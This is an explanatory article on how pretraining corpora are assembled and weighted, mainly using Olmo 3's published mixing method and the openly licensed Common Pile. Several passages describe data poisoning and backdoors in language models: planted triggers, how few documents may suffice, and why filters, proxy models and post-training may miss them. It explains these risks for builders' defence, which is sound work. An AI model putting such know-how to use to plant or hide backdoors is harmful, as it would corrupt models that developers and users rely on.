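# Choosing pretraining data sources when some may be poisoned or machine-written

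## What goes into a pretraining corpus, and why its makers cannot vouch for it

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. It gets most of its knowledge of language and the world from pretraining, a long first stage of training on trillions of words. This text is called the pretraining corpus. Its makers assemble it from sources, which are bodies of text with a common origin, such as a web crawl, a licensed archive or the output of another model. They also decide how much each source contributes.

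The makers of a pretraining corpus choose text that nobody has read in full. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, took the unusual step of publishing all the training data for its model Olmo 3. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that the main corpus holds 5.9 trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of an English word, so one person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 34,000 years to finish. Some of that text may have been written by people who want to tamper with future models, or by other models.

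### Learning by prediction

At each step of pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The loss measures how bad the prediction was, and equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token.

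Suppose each word in "the kettle boils" is one token. If the model, given "the", puts a probability of 1/8 on "kettle", its loss there is 2.08. If it then puts 1/2 on "boils", the loss is 0.69, and the average is 1.39. Perplexity, which is easier to interpret, is *e* raised to the average loss. Here it is 4, meaning the model was on average as unsure as if it were picking among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. The Olmo team mostly uses a variant, bits per byte, which divides the loss by the text's length in bytes so that researchers can compare models that split text into tokens differently.

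Training loss does not measure whether text is true. If a corpus contains "the capital of Australia is Sydney" more often than the correct sentence, a model that favours Sydney has the lower loss. At this stage, protection against false or hostile text can only come from choosing what goes into the corpus.

### One page's way into a corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit has collected repeatedly since 2008. Its November 2026 crawl has 2.2 billion pages. Each crawl includes many addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 479 million of them in that month's crawl of 2.10 billion pages.

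Corpus builders turn such pages into training text with a curation pipeline, a series of programs that extract text and discard most of it. One of the pages might be a hobbyist's guide to adjusting bicycle gears, with a menu, some advertisements, a table of gear ratios and a thread of readers' comments.

The first step is **extraction**, in which a program removes the page's code, menu and advertisements and keeps what looks like the main text. The program uses the page's structure and has no information about who wrote which part. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that readers' comments usually survive this step. The bicycle guide may therefore enter the corpus with comments from several people, most of whom the site's owner doesn't know.

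A **language filter** then estimates which language the text is in. *CuraWeb* (2026), an English corpus drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl, kept a page if a small classifier identified it as English with more than 50 percent confidence. The filter is meant to check only language, so fluent nonsense in English passes.

**Rule-based filters** remove pages based on their address and the form of their text. The Olmo team removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then documents that were very short or very long, had too many symbols or too few letters, repeated themselves, or contained common spam phrases. Together with the language filter, which comes after most of the rules in their pipeline, this cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. The rules also remove useful pages by mistake, and could easily remove one full of gear ratios. According to the *Beam Model Technical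 Report* (2026), a standard set of rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in the technical web text that the AI company Reflection had selected for its model Beam.

**Deduplication** removes copies. Olmo's makers first deleted exact duplicates, which left 12.8 billion documents, then near-duplicates, which left 9.8 billion, and finally long passages repeated across pages, such as standard footers. From each group of near-duplicates, they kept the page with the latest crawl date. That is a sensible way to keep the data fresh, but it doesn't identify which copy is the original or which is correct.

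The remaining pages go through a **quality classifier**. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to train a small model to tell a small set of "good" documents from bulk web text, score every page by its resemblance to the good set, and keep the top-scoring share. For Olmo 3, the good set consisted of instruction-and-answer data, conversations with chatbots and plain-language explanations from an online forum, so "quality" meant resemblance to those kinds of text.

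Such scores may not match human judgments of quality well. Reflection's engineers tested two widely used open classifiers, from the corpora DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, on a small set of hand-picked difficult pages. The two scored 0.65 and 0.52, on a scale where 1 means always ranking a good page above a bad one and 0.5 is chance. The company's own classifier, trained on several hundred thousand labels that a large language model assigned using a handwritten prompt, scored 0.91. The engineers' main test was whether their classifier's ranking helped training, and it did. A model trained with DCLM's ranking would have needed about 1.35 times as much compute to reach the same loss on general web text as one trained with Reflection's.

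Teams order the steps differently and set different thresholds. But *FLUX* (2026), which describes another such pipeline, calls the core design of the existing ones "largely homogeneous", so they probably share their blind spots. The most serious is that no step checks whether a text is true or why somebody wrote it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reaches this conclusion from tests of four public pipelines, which responded to a document's format and let errors in its content through. Graf and colleagues made a more direct comparison by replacing the comments on real pages with hostile ones, in a simulation, and running the extracted text through the filters used for Olmo 3. About 5.5 percent of the pages got through, compared with 7.2 percent with the original comments. The filters removed most pages either way, and the hostility of the comments made little difference.

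### Web, licensed and synthetic text

Web text is by far the largest kind of source. After cleaning, the Olmo team's pool held 8.1 trillion tokens of web text, compared with 972 billion from academic PDFs and 137 billion of computer code, both also gathered from the public internet. Reflection started with 245 billion raw pages. Removing exact duplicates left 111 trillion tokens of English text, and the rest of the pipeline reduced that to 9.7 trillion.

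Licensed and public-domain text comes with a known right to use it, and often with a better record of where it came from. It includes out-of-copyright books, government documents, and openly licensed works such as Wikipedia. There is much less of it. The English Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 3.7 billion tokens to Olmo's pool, less than 0.05% of the total. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model trained only on openly licensed text. Its corpus came to 20.1 billion tokens, and the paper describes the choice as trading scale for provenance, the record of where a text came from, who could change it and when. A licence settles only part of that, since anyone can attach an open licence to a false statement.

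The third kind is synthetic data, training text that developers deliberately had a model write. Often the model rephrases an existing document, such as by turning a web page into questions and answers, and sometimes it writes a new one. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) released 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text with *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, which cites an earlier project, Nemotron-CC, whose makers rephrased two trillion. The developers know which model wrote the text, from what original and with what instructions, but they know no more than before about whether the original was honest.

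### Choosing the weights

Filtering decides about single documents. The makers also have to settle the mixture, the share of training tokens that each source supplies. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, state the problem formally. Give each of *n* sources a weight *k*, with no weight below zero and all of them adding up to 1. A source's weight is the probability that the next piece of training text comes from it. The best set of weights is then

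$$\mathbf{k}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{k}} L_{\text{val}}(\theta(\mathbf{k}))$$

where θ(**k**) is the model that results from training on the mixture **k**, and L<sub>val</sub> is its loss on held-out text, that is, text kept out of the training data. Evaluating even one candidate exactly would take a full training run. Teams therefore usually try out mixtures on small, cheap proxy models, or fall back on simple rules such as weighting each source by its size.

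Giving a small source a heavy weight also means training on its text more than once. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones, an average of 1.7 full passes, or epochs, overall and 2.3 for code. Any bad document in a heavily weighted source is repeated as often as the good ones.

The formula works if loss on the held-out text fairly measures what the makers want from the model. Three kinds of contamination interfere with that measurement in different ways.

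**Poisoning** means placing text in training data to change how a model behaves. The attacker may want the model to favour a product, repeat a false claim or perform worse. One form is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present, so a model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests. Held-out loss gives almost no warning of poisoning because the amount of poisoned text is so small. Based on earlier experiments, Graf and colleagues assume that 250 documents are enough for a backdoor. At a thousand tokens each, those documents would make up one in every 24 million tokens of Olmo 3's corpus. The attacker can also study the published filters and change the text when the filters change.

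**Benchmark leakage** is the presence of test questions in the training data. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and a model that has already seen the answers can score higher than its ability warrants. Leakage usually happens without malice, when people copy tests onto web pages and into other datasets. It can also distort the choice of sources, because a source that contains the test looks better than it is and gets a larger weight.

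Builders can at least search for leakage, since they have the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues looked for matching runs of words in the data for a later stage of training and found entire test sets, many of them inside well-known datasets. They then trained the model with and without the leaked material. Scores on some benchmarks, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD, were substantially lower without it. But the model did better without it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had leaked completely, probably because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test. The size and even the direction of the distortion are therefore hard to predict.

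**Unlabelled machine-written text** is a growing part of the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24 percent of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Most people who publish it are not trying to influence training data. A shop owner might have a chatbot write product descriptions, for example, and these may well be accurate. The worry is that each generation of models learns more from the output of earlier ones, possibly losing variety or accuracy. Researchers disagree about how serious that is. This text could be identical to synthetic data, but builders have no record of how it was produced. They also cannot remove it by dropping one source, because it is spread across the web. Olmo 3's Common Crawl text stops at the end of 2024, which limits the machine-written share but also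 leaves out everything people have published on the web since.

A single document can fall into more than one of these categories. An attacker can use a model to write poisoned text, and a synthetic dataset can contain leaked test questions.

### What comes after pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of training, and its effects matter to users only if they survive the later stages. Midtraining comes next. It also trains the model to predict the next token, but on a much smaller and more selective body of text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, more than half of them from datasets that the team labels synthetic, mostly mathematics, code, questions with answers, and worked reasoning. A further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the size of the model, trained it to handle long documents.

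Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards successful attempts. Post-training can weaken a habit learned from poisoned pretraining text, or leave it in place. Backdoors are a particular worry because post-training does not directly correct the model's response to a trigger that never appears during that stage.

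The order also affects how much a single document counts. A document used once in midtraining makes up about sixty times as large a share of that stage as it would of Olmo 3's pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, so they concentrated their search for leaked test questions on midtraining and the long-document stage.

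## How the makers of Olmo 3 chose and weighed their sources

The Olmo team had 9.3 trillion tokens of cleaned text and a pretraining budget of about 6 trillion, so it had to leave some text out, and it chose to use other text several times. Ettinger and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they arrived at the resulting mix of six sources, called Dolma 3 Mix. The last column shows the average number of passes over each source, calculated as tokens used divided by tokens available.

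| Source | Available (billion tokens) | Used (billion tokens) | Share of the mixture | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Computer code from GitHub | 137 | 409 | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages (FineMath) | 34.1 | 152 | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Preprints with their original formulas | 21.4 | 50.8 | 0.9% | 2.4 |
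| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The mathematical pages also come from Common Crawl, in a version that preserves formulas, so nearly 79 percent of the mixture comes from that archive. The PDFs come from the team's own crawler, which started from academic sites, identified itself to site owners and stayed out of paywalled pages. Wikipedia's share is surprisingly tiny. Olmo's makers used only about two thirds of the encyclopaedic text they had, although a common rule of thumb, according to the survey of data mixing by Chen and colleagues, is to give encyclopaedias extra weight because of their quality.

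Before weighing its sources, the Olmo 3 team limited pretraining to those that could supply enough tokens to make a difference, and saved small, valuable ones for midtraining. It also kept collections of questions and answers out of pretraining, partly because their outsized effect on test results would have obscured the effects of the other sources.

### From rules of thumb to fitted curves

The cheapest way to set weights is by a fixed rule. Builders can give every source the same weight, or weight each by its size. A compromise called temperature sampling starts from each source's share *p* of the available text and computes

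$$k_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

When *T* = 1, each source's weight is proportional to its size, and as *T* grows, the weights approach equality. The rule takes almost no compute to apply, but it doesn't account for how useful each source is.

In 2023 Xie and colleagues proposed DoReMi, which derives the weights from small training runs. It first trains a small reference model, then trains a second small model on the same sources, repeatedly raising the weight of sources that the second model predicts worse than the reference model does. The large model trains with the average of the weights used along the way. Later methods mostly trained many proxy models instead, each on one fixed mixture. RegMix, by Liu and colleagues, trained 512 tiny models on mixtures of 17 sources and fitted decision trees to the results to predict how well any other mixture would do.

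Ye and colleagues fitted a formula instead, which they called a data mixing law. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, give it in essentially this form:

$$L_i(\mathbf{k}) \approx c_i + b_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\,k_j\Big)$$

*L<sub>i</sub>* is the loss on test text *i*, and *k<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of source *j*. No mixture gets the loss below the constant *c<sub>i</sub>*. The important numbers are the *t<sub>ij</sub>*, which measure how much source *j* changes the loss on text *i*. A negative value means that the source lowers the loss.

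Dai and Zheng also suggest why a source's weight affects the loss on text from very different sources. They treat knowledge as a long list of skills, a few common and most rare. Code and legal text share the common ones, such as grammar, but have different rare ones. A model of limited size can learn only so many skills, so with more code in the mixture it learns more rare coding skills and fewer rare legal ones. In their simplest version, the *n*-th most common skill appears with probability proportional to *n*<sup>−α</sup>, and if the model learns the first *x* skills, the rest add a loss proportional to *x*<sup>−(α−1)</sup>. With α = 2, learning twice as many skills halves that loss. A fuller version also assumes that the model learns a skill less precisely when it sees fewer examples of it, which favours giving harder sources extra weight. This version fitted measured losses better than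 earlier formulas, with fewer adjustable numbers.

### The three steps used for Olmo 3

The Olmo team's method trains many proxy models, as RegMix does, and uses the curve from the mixing laws. The team weighed the sources against each other, and also weighed 24 topics within the web text, 24 within the PDFs, and the programming languages within the code.

Ettinger and colleagues first trained the proxy models, about five per source or topic, or 120 for 24 topics. Each has 30 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, compared with 32 billion in the larger Olmo 3 model. Each was trained on 3 billion tokens in a random mixture, with most mixtures close to the natural proportions of the available text. Training all 120 took less than a ten-thousandth of the computation used for the 32-billion-parameter model.

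In the second step, the team tested every proxy model and fitted a separate curve for each benchmark. Models this small get most benchmark questions wrong, so counting right answers would give little information. The team instead measured bits per byte on the correct answers, which falls as a model assigns them higher probability.

In the third step, a program searches for the mixture with the lowest predicted average. Without a limit on repetition, it would often give so much weight to small sources that the final run would have to repeat them dozens of times. The team therefore capped repetition at roughly four to seven passes, which limits how much weight each small source can get.

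Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested several of these choices in *Olmix*. Proxy models with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixtures in much the same order as models with a billion did, with a rank correlation above 0.89 (1 would mean identical order). The correlation was 0.73 for proxy models with one million parameters, the size RegMix used. They also found that the number of proxy models needed grows in proportion to the number of sources. The best type of curve depends on how many proxy models it is fitted to, which may be why earlier papers each recommended a different one.

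### A toy example

Suppose a team will train on 100 billion tokens and has 200 billion tokens of web text, 5 billion of scientific papers and 7.5 billion of code. It cares about two tests, one of general knowledge and one of coding. Three of its proxy models might come out like this (all numbers invented, lower is better):

| Web / papers / code | Knowledge | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 0.890 | 0.764 |
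| 40 / 50 / 10 | 0.860 | 0.764 |
| 40 / 10 / 50 | 1.000 | 0.449 |

Replacing web text with papers helps a little on knowledge and does nothing for coding. Replacing it with code helps a lot on coding and hurts on knowledge. With a dozen more such runs, the team could fit two curves:

$$L_{\text{knowledge}} = 0.8 + 0.6\,e^{-2k_{\text{web}}-3k_{\text{papers}}}, \qquad L_{\text{coding}} = 0.4 + 0.6\,e^{-5k_{\text{code}}}$$

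It can now compare any mixtures it likes without training anything.

| Way of choosing | Web / papers / code | Knowledge | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By size | 94 / 2 / 4 | 0.885 | 0.903 | 0.894 |
| Temperature sampling, *T* = 2 | 74 / 12 / 14 | 0.896 | 0.693 | 0.795 |
| Fitted optimum, no limits | 0 / 56 / 44 | 0.911 | 0.467 | 0.689 |
| Fitted optimum, at most four passes | 50 / 20 / 30 | 0.921 | 0.534 | 0.728 |

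Without a limit on repetition, the optimal mix contains no web text and would need eleven passes over the papers. The curves predict a good result for this mix only because they don't account for repetition. With a limit of four passes, papers can fill at most 20 percent of the run and code at most 30 percent. The optimal mix then uses the maximum of both, and web text fills the remaining half because there is enough of it.

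### What the chosen weights achieved

For the real web text, the method shifted weight strongly towards science, mathematics and software. Ettinger and colleagues tested the new mixture on models with a billion parameters. It lowered bits per byte by an average of 0.056 across 54 tasks compared with the natural proportions. Performance fell on 13 tasks, by no more than 0.035 bits per byte on any of them.

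The team also ran the search for one kind of test at a time, and trained a billion-parameter model on each resulting mixture (bits per byte, lower is better):

| Mixture | Questions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Optimised for questions | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Optimised for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Optimised for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
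| Olmo 3's mixture | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

Every optimised mixture beat the natural one on every measure, so the method works as its makers intended. The report attributes the final mixture's slightly worse scores to trade-offs between several goals, but that can't fully explain them, because the mixture optimised for mathematics beat the final one on both mathematics and question answering and lost only slightly on code. The team built the final mixture in rounds and froze the earlier weights, which may also have lowered its scores.

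In midtraining, the optimised topic weights did no better than the natural ones, so the team dropped the optimised weights for that stage.

### Repeating the best pages

The weights determine how much text to take from a topic such as health, but not which pages. To choose pages, Olmo's makers preferred what they call quality-aware upsampling, which varies how often a page appears according to its quality score. The usual method, flat filtering, keeps every page above some score and drops the rest. If the pool holds a trillion tokens and the run needs 250 billion, flat filtering takes the best quarter once, while upsampling could take the best 5 percent three times and the next 10 percent once.

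In practice the team used a smooth curve for each topic. If *x* is a page's quality rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the page appears on average

$$f(x) = C\,(x-a)^p\,e^{\lambda(x-a)}$$

times when *x* is at least *a*, and never otherwise. The team set *a* to 0.4, which discards the bottom 40 percent. A program then looked for values of *C*, *p* and λ that supply the required number of tokens without repeating the best 5 percent more than seven times on average. For an average of 0.55 passes, the figure for the web text as a whole, one solution has *p* = 2, λ = 0 and *C* ≈ 7.6. The best 5 percent of pages then appear about 2.5 times each. Around the 72nd percentile, roughly four pages in five get in, and just above the 40th almost none do.

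Ettinger and colleagues compared this with flat filtering on billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. They set the amount of repetition to imitate a full-length run, where a stricter filter leaves less text and so requires more passes over it.

| Selection | Passes | Questions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 50% | 1.1 | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Best 30% | 1.8 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
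| Best 10% | 5.6 | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Best 5% | 11.1 | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Quality-aware upsampling | varies | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

Upsampling did best on all three kinds of test, most clearly on code and mathematics. In another experiment, the team combined upsampling with the topic weights and scored 0.993 on questions, 0.758 on mathematics and 0.783 on code. Topic weights alone scored 1.005, 0.778 and 0.872, and upsampling alone scored 1.022, 0.821 and 0.809. The scores for upsampling alone are much worse than those in the table, so the two experiments must have used different set-ups, and scores are mainly useful for comparisons within each experiment.

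The method depends heavily on the quality classifier. A false or hostile page that scores in the top 5 percent enters the corpus and may appear in it several times.

### When a source arrives late

Corpus builders rarely have all their sources at the start. The Olmo team finished preparing its PDFs long after the web text, and repeating the whole search after every change would have taken a lot of compute. *Olmix* describes the team's shortcut, which keeps the proportions among the old sources fixed, treats them as a single source, and searches only for the weights of that combined source and the new one. In the toy example, the combined source is 50 percent web, 20 percent papers and 30 percent code. If the search gives a new collection of forum posts 10 percent of the mix, the others fall to 45, 18 and 27 percent.

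The shortcut works poorly when a new source serves the same purpose as an old one. A second code collection should mostly reduce the first one's share, but freezing the old proportions also shrinks the shares of web text and papers. In such cases, Chen and colleagues also recompute the weights of the affected old sources. They tested both versions over five successive changes, ending with 64 sources and topics. The shortcut achieved 95 percent of the improvement from full recalculation with 74 percent fewer proxy models. Recomputing the affected weights as well achieved 98 percent with 67 percent fewer.

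The same procedure covers removing and revising sources, so a team that discovers tampering before the final run can drop the source and rebalance the rest with little extra compute. Dropping the source after the run doesn't help, because the model has already learned from the text.

### Why small experiments can mislead

The method uses small runs to predict a large one, and repeated data can make the prediction wrong. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Repetition Mismatch* by mixing WikiText, a 117-million-token set of Wikipedia's best articles, with text from a large supply of web data. They trained models of up to 1.17 billion parameters on about 3.7 billion tokens and measured the loss on unseen Wikipedia articles. For the largest model, the best mixture was 15 percent WikiText, or about five passes over it. When they ran the same search with a sixteenth of the tokens,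 the best mixture was all WikiText. That makes sense for the short run, where it means only two passes over WikiText, but the same mixture would mean 32 passes in the full run.

They fix this by shrinking the sources along with the run. If *T* is the number of training tokens, *h* the share drawn from the small source and *n* that source's size in tokens, the full run makes *Th*/*n* passes over the source. Dividing both *T* and *n* by 16 leaves that number unchanged. With WikiText cut to a sixteenth of its size, a single set of short runs came within 10 percentage points of the best mixture, compared with 85 points before the cut. With medical abstracts in place of WikiText, the error fell from 70 points to 15.

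The ordinary method can catch up if researchers repeat the search at two run lengths and extend the trend. This brought the error for WikiText down to 9 points, but used 19 percent of the full run's tokens per mixture tried, compared with 6 percent for the fix. The fix therefore still saves tokens, though less than the first comparison suggests. With two small sources besides the web, one set of short runs was no longer enough, but two sets were enough for a model with 757 million parameters. Zhou and colleagues could not test the fix at anything near the scale of Olmo 3, and they measured only loss on the small sources, not benchmark performance.

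The fix made matters worse at 30 million parameters. A model that small does best with about 24 passes over WikiText in the full run, and a sixteenth of the articles contains too little for it to learn from. Olmo's proxy models are also this size. Each trained on 3 billion tokens, fewer than the smallest source holds, so they presumably repeated nothing, whereas the final run went through the mathematical pages four and a half times. The cap on repetition gives some protection, since earlier work cited by Zhou and colleagues found that repeated text stays nearly as useful as new text for about four passes.

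### How leaked test questions make a source look good

If the papers in the toy example taught a model nothing except leaked answers to the knowledge test, the proxy models could have the same scores, and the papers would still get their 20 percent.

The danger is greater in midtraining, where the Olmo team tested candidate sources one at a time. It continued training a partly trained model on 5 billion tokens from the candidate and 5 billion of web text, then compared it with a copy trained further on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For example, a set of multiple-choice questions made from Reddit posts raised the score on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered one of the mathematics scores from 6.1 to 4.5. Flan, an older collection of instructions and answers, also did well in these tests and was added to the mixture. Its makers had built it by putting benchmark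 questions into templates, and it turned out to be among the sources with the most leaked material.

To find such material, Ettinger and colleagues wrote a program called decon. It checks short runs of words from each document against an index of all the benchmarks. Where one matches, the program extends the comparison in both directions until too many runs fail to match. It then calculates how much of the test question the passage contains:

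$$O = \frac{\sum_{x \in U_t \cap U_e} \text{idf}(x)}{\sum_{y \in U_e} \text{idf}(y)}$$

*U<sub>e</sub>* is the set of word runs in the question and *U<sub>t</sub>* the set in the passage. The factor idf is larger for rarer runs, so a shared "which of the following is" adds little to the score. When a test has a question, an answer and a reading passage, the program normally weights the matches 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the team removed documents whose total exceeded a threshold. The passage counts least because it often comes from a public text that a corpus may contain for reasons unrelated to the test. The team had to revise the first version because it failed on two reading tests, DROP and SQuAD. The program only compares words, so it may well miss a paraphrased question.

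Scores on some benchmarks were lower after cleaning, but the drop is hard to interpret. Along with the test questions, the team removed the benchmarks' official practice questions, including more than 60,000 for DROP alone, because it used some of these for testing too. Some of the drop may therefore come from losing practice material rather than leaked test questions. The team also compared whole mixtures with and without the leaks, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much the leaks contributed to Flan's good results.

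The team also didn't use the program until the last of five rounds of midtraining trials, so in the earlier rounds it judged sources with the leaks still in them. It searched for leaks mainly in the later stages, although the pretraining weights also depended on benchmark answers. Leaks in the web text probably did little harm, because each proxy model trains on less than one two-thousandth of that text and would miss nearly all leaked pages. Leaks in a small source are more of a concern, since each proxy model sees a larger part of it.

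A source can fit a test too closely even when none of the test's questions have leaked into it. The team had a model write 100 variations on each of the MATH benchmark's 7,500 practice problems. Training on these variations raised the MATH score by 13.2 points and lowered the MMLU score by about 2. The source's value depends almost entirely on which of the two tests the builders care about.

### Which websites to crawl

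This weighing starts from pages that have already been collected. Common Crawl can fetch only part of the web, and it decides how much to take from each host (roughly, a single website) largely by how central the host is in the network of links. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) examined whether this method serves language model makers, using ten classifiers like those corpus builders use to score quality or topic.

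About half of the variation in quality scores was between hosts and half between pages on the same host. A few pages are therefore a fair guide to the rest of a site. The average quality of three pages correlated at 0.53 with that of the remaining pages. Ostendorff simulated a crawler that samples three pages per host and then fetches everything from the hosts with the best samples. On a small crawl budget, it collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as a crawler that takes the same number of pages from every host, but this fell to 1.7 times on larger budgets. Selecting by link centrality barely helped.

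Across 5.7 million hosts, Common Crawl's coverage of a host had almost no relation to the host's quality (a correlation of −0.08). Ostendorff estimates that one crawl from early 2024 missed 58 million good pages whose addresses it already had, many of them from news publishers and scholarly archives. This is hardly a failure, since Common Crawl is meant to be a broad sample of the web.

These results come from simulations on pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and Ostendorff trained no models on the selected text. "Good" means only that a classifier gave a page a high score, and the classifiers disagree. The one from DCLM, whose recipe Olmo's makers largely followed, showed no agreement with the filter behind the estimate of 58 million. A crawler of this kind would also take more text from fewer sites, so it would matter more whether each site's owner is honest, and three well-written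 pages are no evidence that the owner is.

### Trust as a limit on the weights

Every step in Olmo's search for weights, from the proxy models to the final optimum, is based on how much a source helps on tests. The calculation includes no measure of whether a source's authors are honest, and the proxy models would be unlikely to reveal dishonesty by accident. Graf and colleagues assume that 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor. If that many were spread through a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, only about one proxy model in eight would train on any of them. The backdoor also would not show in the benchmark scores.

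When the Olmo team considered who was behind a text, it did so outside the calculation, for example by blocking the addresses of known spam sites and by starting its PDF crawler from academic ones. But the calculation already has ceilings for sources that would run out of text, and builders could add lower ones for sources that strangers can easily alter. If the team in the toy example distrusted its code and capped it at 10 percent, the best mixture would be 70 percent web text, 20 percent papers and 10 percent code, and the predicted average would worsen from 0.728 to 0.823. The method can thus estimate the effect of a ceiling, but it doesn't help builders decide whether to set it at 10 percent or 25.

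## The Common Pile: training only on openly licensed text

Builders who distrust some of their sources can cap them, as in the toy example, or exclude every source that fails some test of origin. The best-documented test of origin is a legal one. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of text that anyone may use, change and share, and trained two models called Comma on nothing else. They were concerned with copyright and consent, not security, but they had to establish who owned the text in each of 30 sources, and a builder worried about poisoning would want to know much the same thing.

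### Checking the licences

The team accepted text in the public domain, such as US government documents and books published in the United States before 1929. It also accepted text under licences that allow use for any purpose, including common software licences and the Creative Commons licence CC BY, which requires only credit to the author. It rejected text under licences that forbid commercial use or changes.

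The main difficulty was "license laundering", the paper's term for redistributing a copyrighted work under a licence without the right to do so. A wiki of song lyrics may carry an open licence that no songwriter agreed to, and a program that looks for licence notices would accept it. Kandpal and colleagues therefore used only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. This ruled out several popular collections, including OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers whose licence data is unreliable. They also hand-picked over 2,000 YouTube channels that publish their own material, and transcribed 1.1 million videos from them.

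The Common Pile team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for ordinary web pages with Creative Commons notices. Such a notice often applies only to a photograph on the page, so people checked the thousand domains with the most text and kept 537. The team also downloaded about 330,000 independent wikis and removed those that looked like collections of lyrics or transcripts.

A licence on a whole dataset can mislead too. The licence on FineWeb, a web corpus, covers the collection but not the pages in it, whose writers keep their rights. Kandpal and colleagues also left out datasets written by language models, because nobody has settled whether a developer can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. They acknowledge that some laundered text may have got through.

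### From eight terabytes to a training mixture

The headline size is a little misleading, because nearly two thirds of the raw text is computer code, and the filters removed about 95 percent of that. These are ten of the 30 sources, with the number of passes over each in a training run of one trillion tokens:

| Source | Raw (GB) | Filtered (GB) | Passes | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers (peS2o) | 188 | 183 | 6 | 27.4% |
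| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 104 | 90 | 6 | 13.5% |
| Computer code | 4,775 | 260 | 2 | 13.0% |
| Creative Commons web pages | 260 | 58 | 6 | 8.7% |
| Wikipedia and its sister wikis | 91 | 57 | 6 | 8.6% |
| Discussions on GitHub | 55 | 40 | 6 | 6.1% |
| US patents | 1,003 | 661 | 0.25 | 4.1% |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 159 | 147 | 1 | 3.7% |
| Independent wikis | 438 | 14 | 4 | 1.4% |
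| Books from before 1929 | 74 | 46 | 1 | 1.2% |

After filtering, the 30 sources totaled 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens. This is about a twentieth of what the Olmo team had.

The team trained a separate small model on each of the larger sources, compared the models' test scores, and then chose the weights by judgement, with a limit of six passes over any source. Optimising the mixture automatically did no better. Patents are by far the largest source after filtering, but their language is so repetitive and unusual that the team used only a quarter of them.

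### Comma against models trained on web text

Both Comma models have 7 billion parameters. One was trained on one trillion tokens, and the other on two trillion by going through the same mixture twice. Kandpal and colleagues compared them with models of the same size and token count whose makers had used unlicensed text. They used five models at one trillion tokens, including Meta's first Llama, and three at two trillion, including Llama 2. The table shows Comma's score on each test next to the best score among the comparison models.

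| Test | Comma, 1 trillion | Best of five rivals | Comma, 2 trillion | Best of three rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 52.8 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 49.5 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 68.4 | 70.5 | 71.8 | 69.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 42.4 | 45.2 | 49.8 | 48.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 75.7 | 75.4 | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| HellaSwag (continuing everyday descriptions) | 62.6 | 77.6 | 64.4 | 76.2 |
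| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 47.0 | 51.2 | 46.2 | 52.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 59.4 | 63.3 | 64.0 | 66.6 |
| PIQA (practical physical tasks) | 70.8 | 78.0 | 72.5 | 77.9 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 50.8 | 50.3 | 52.3 | 51.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.5 | 27.6 | 44.2 | 43.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 35.5 | 33.9 | 41.5 | 43.8 |
| Average of the best single model | 54.7 | 54.5 | 57.4 | 58.8 |

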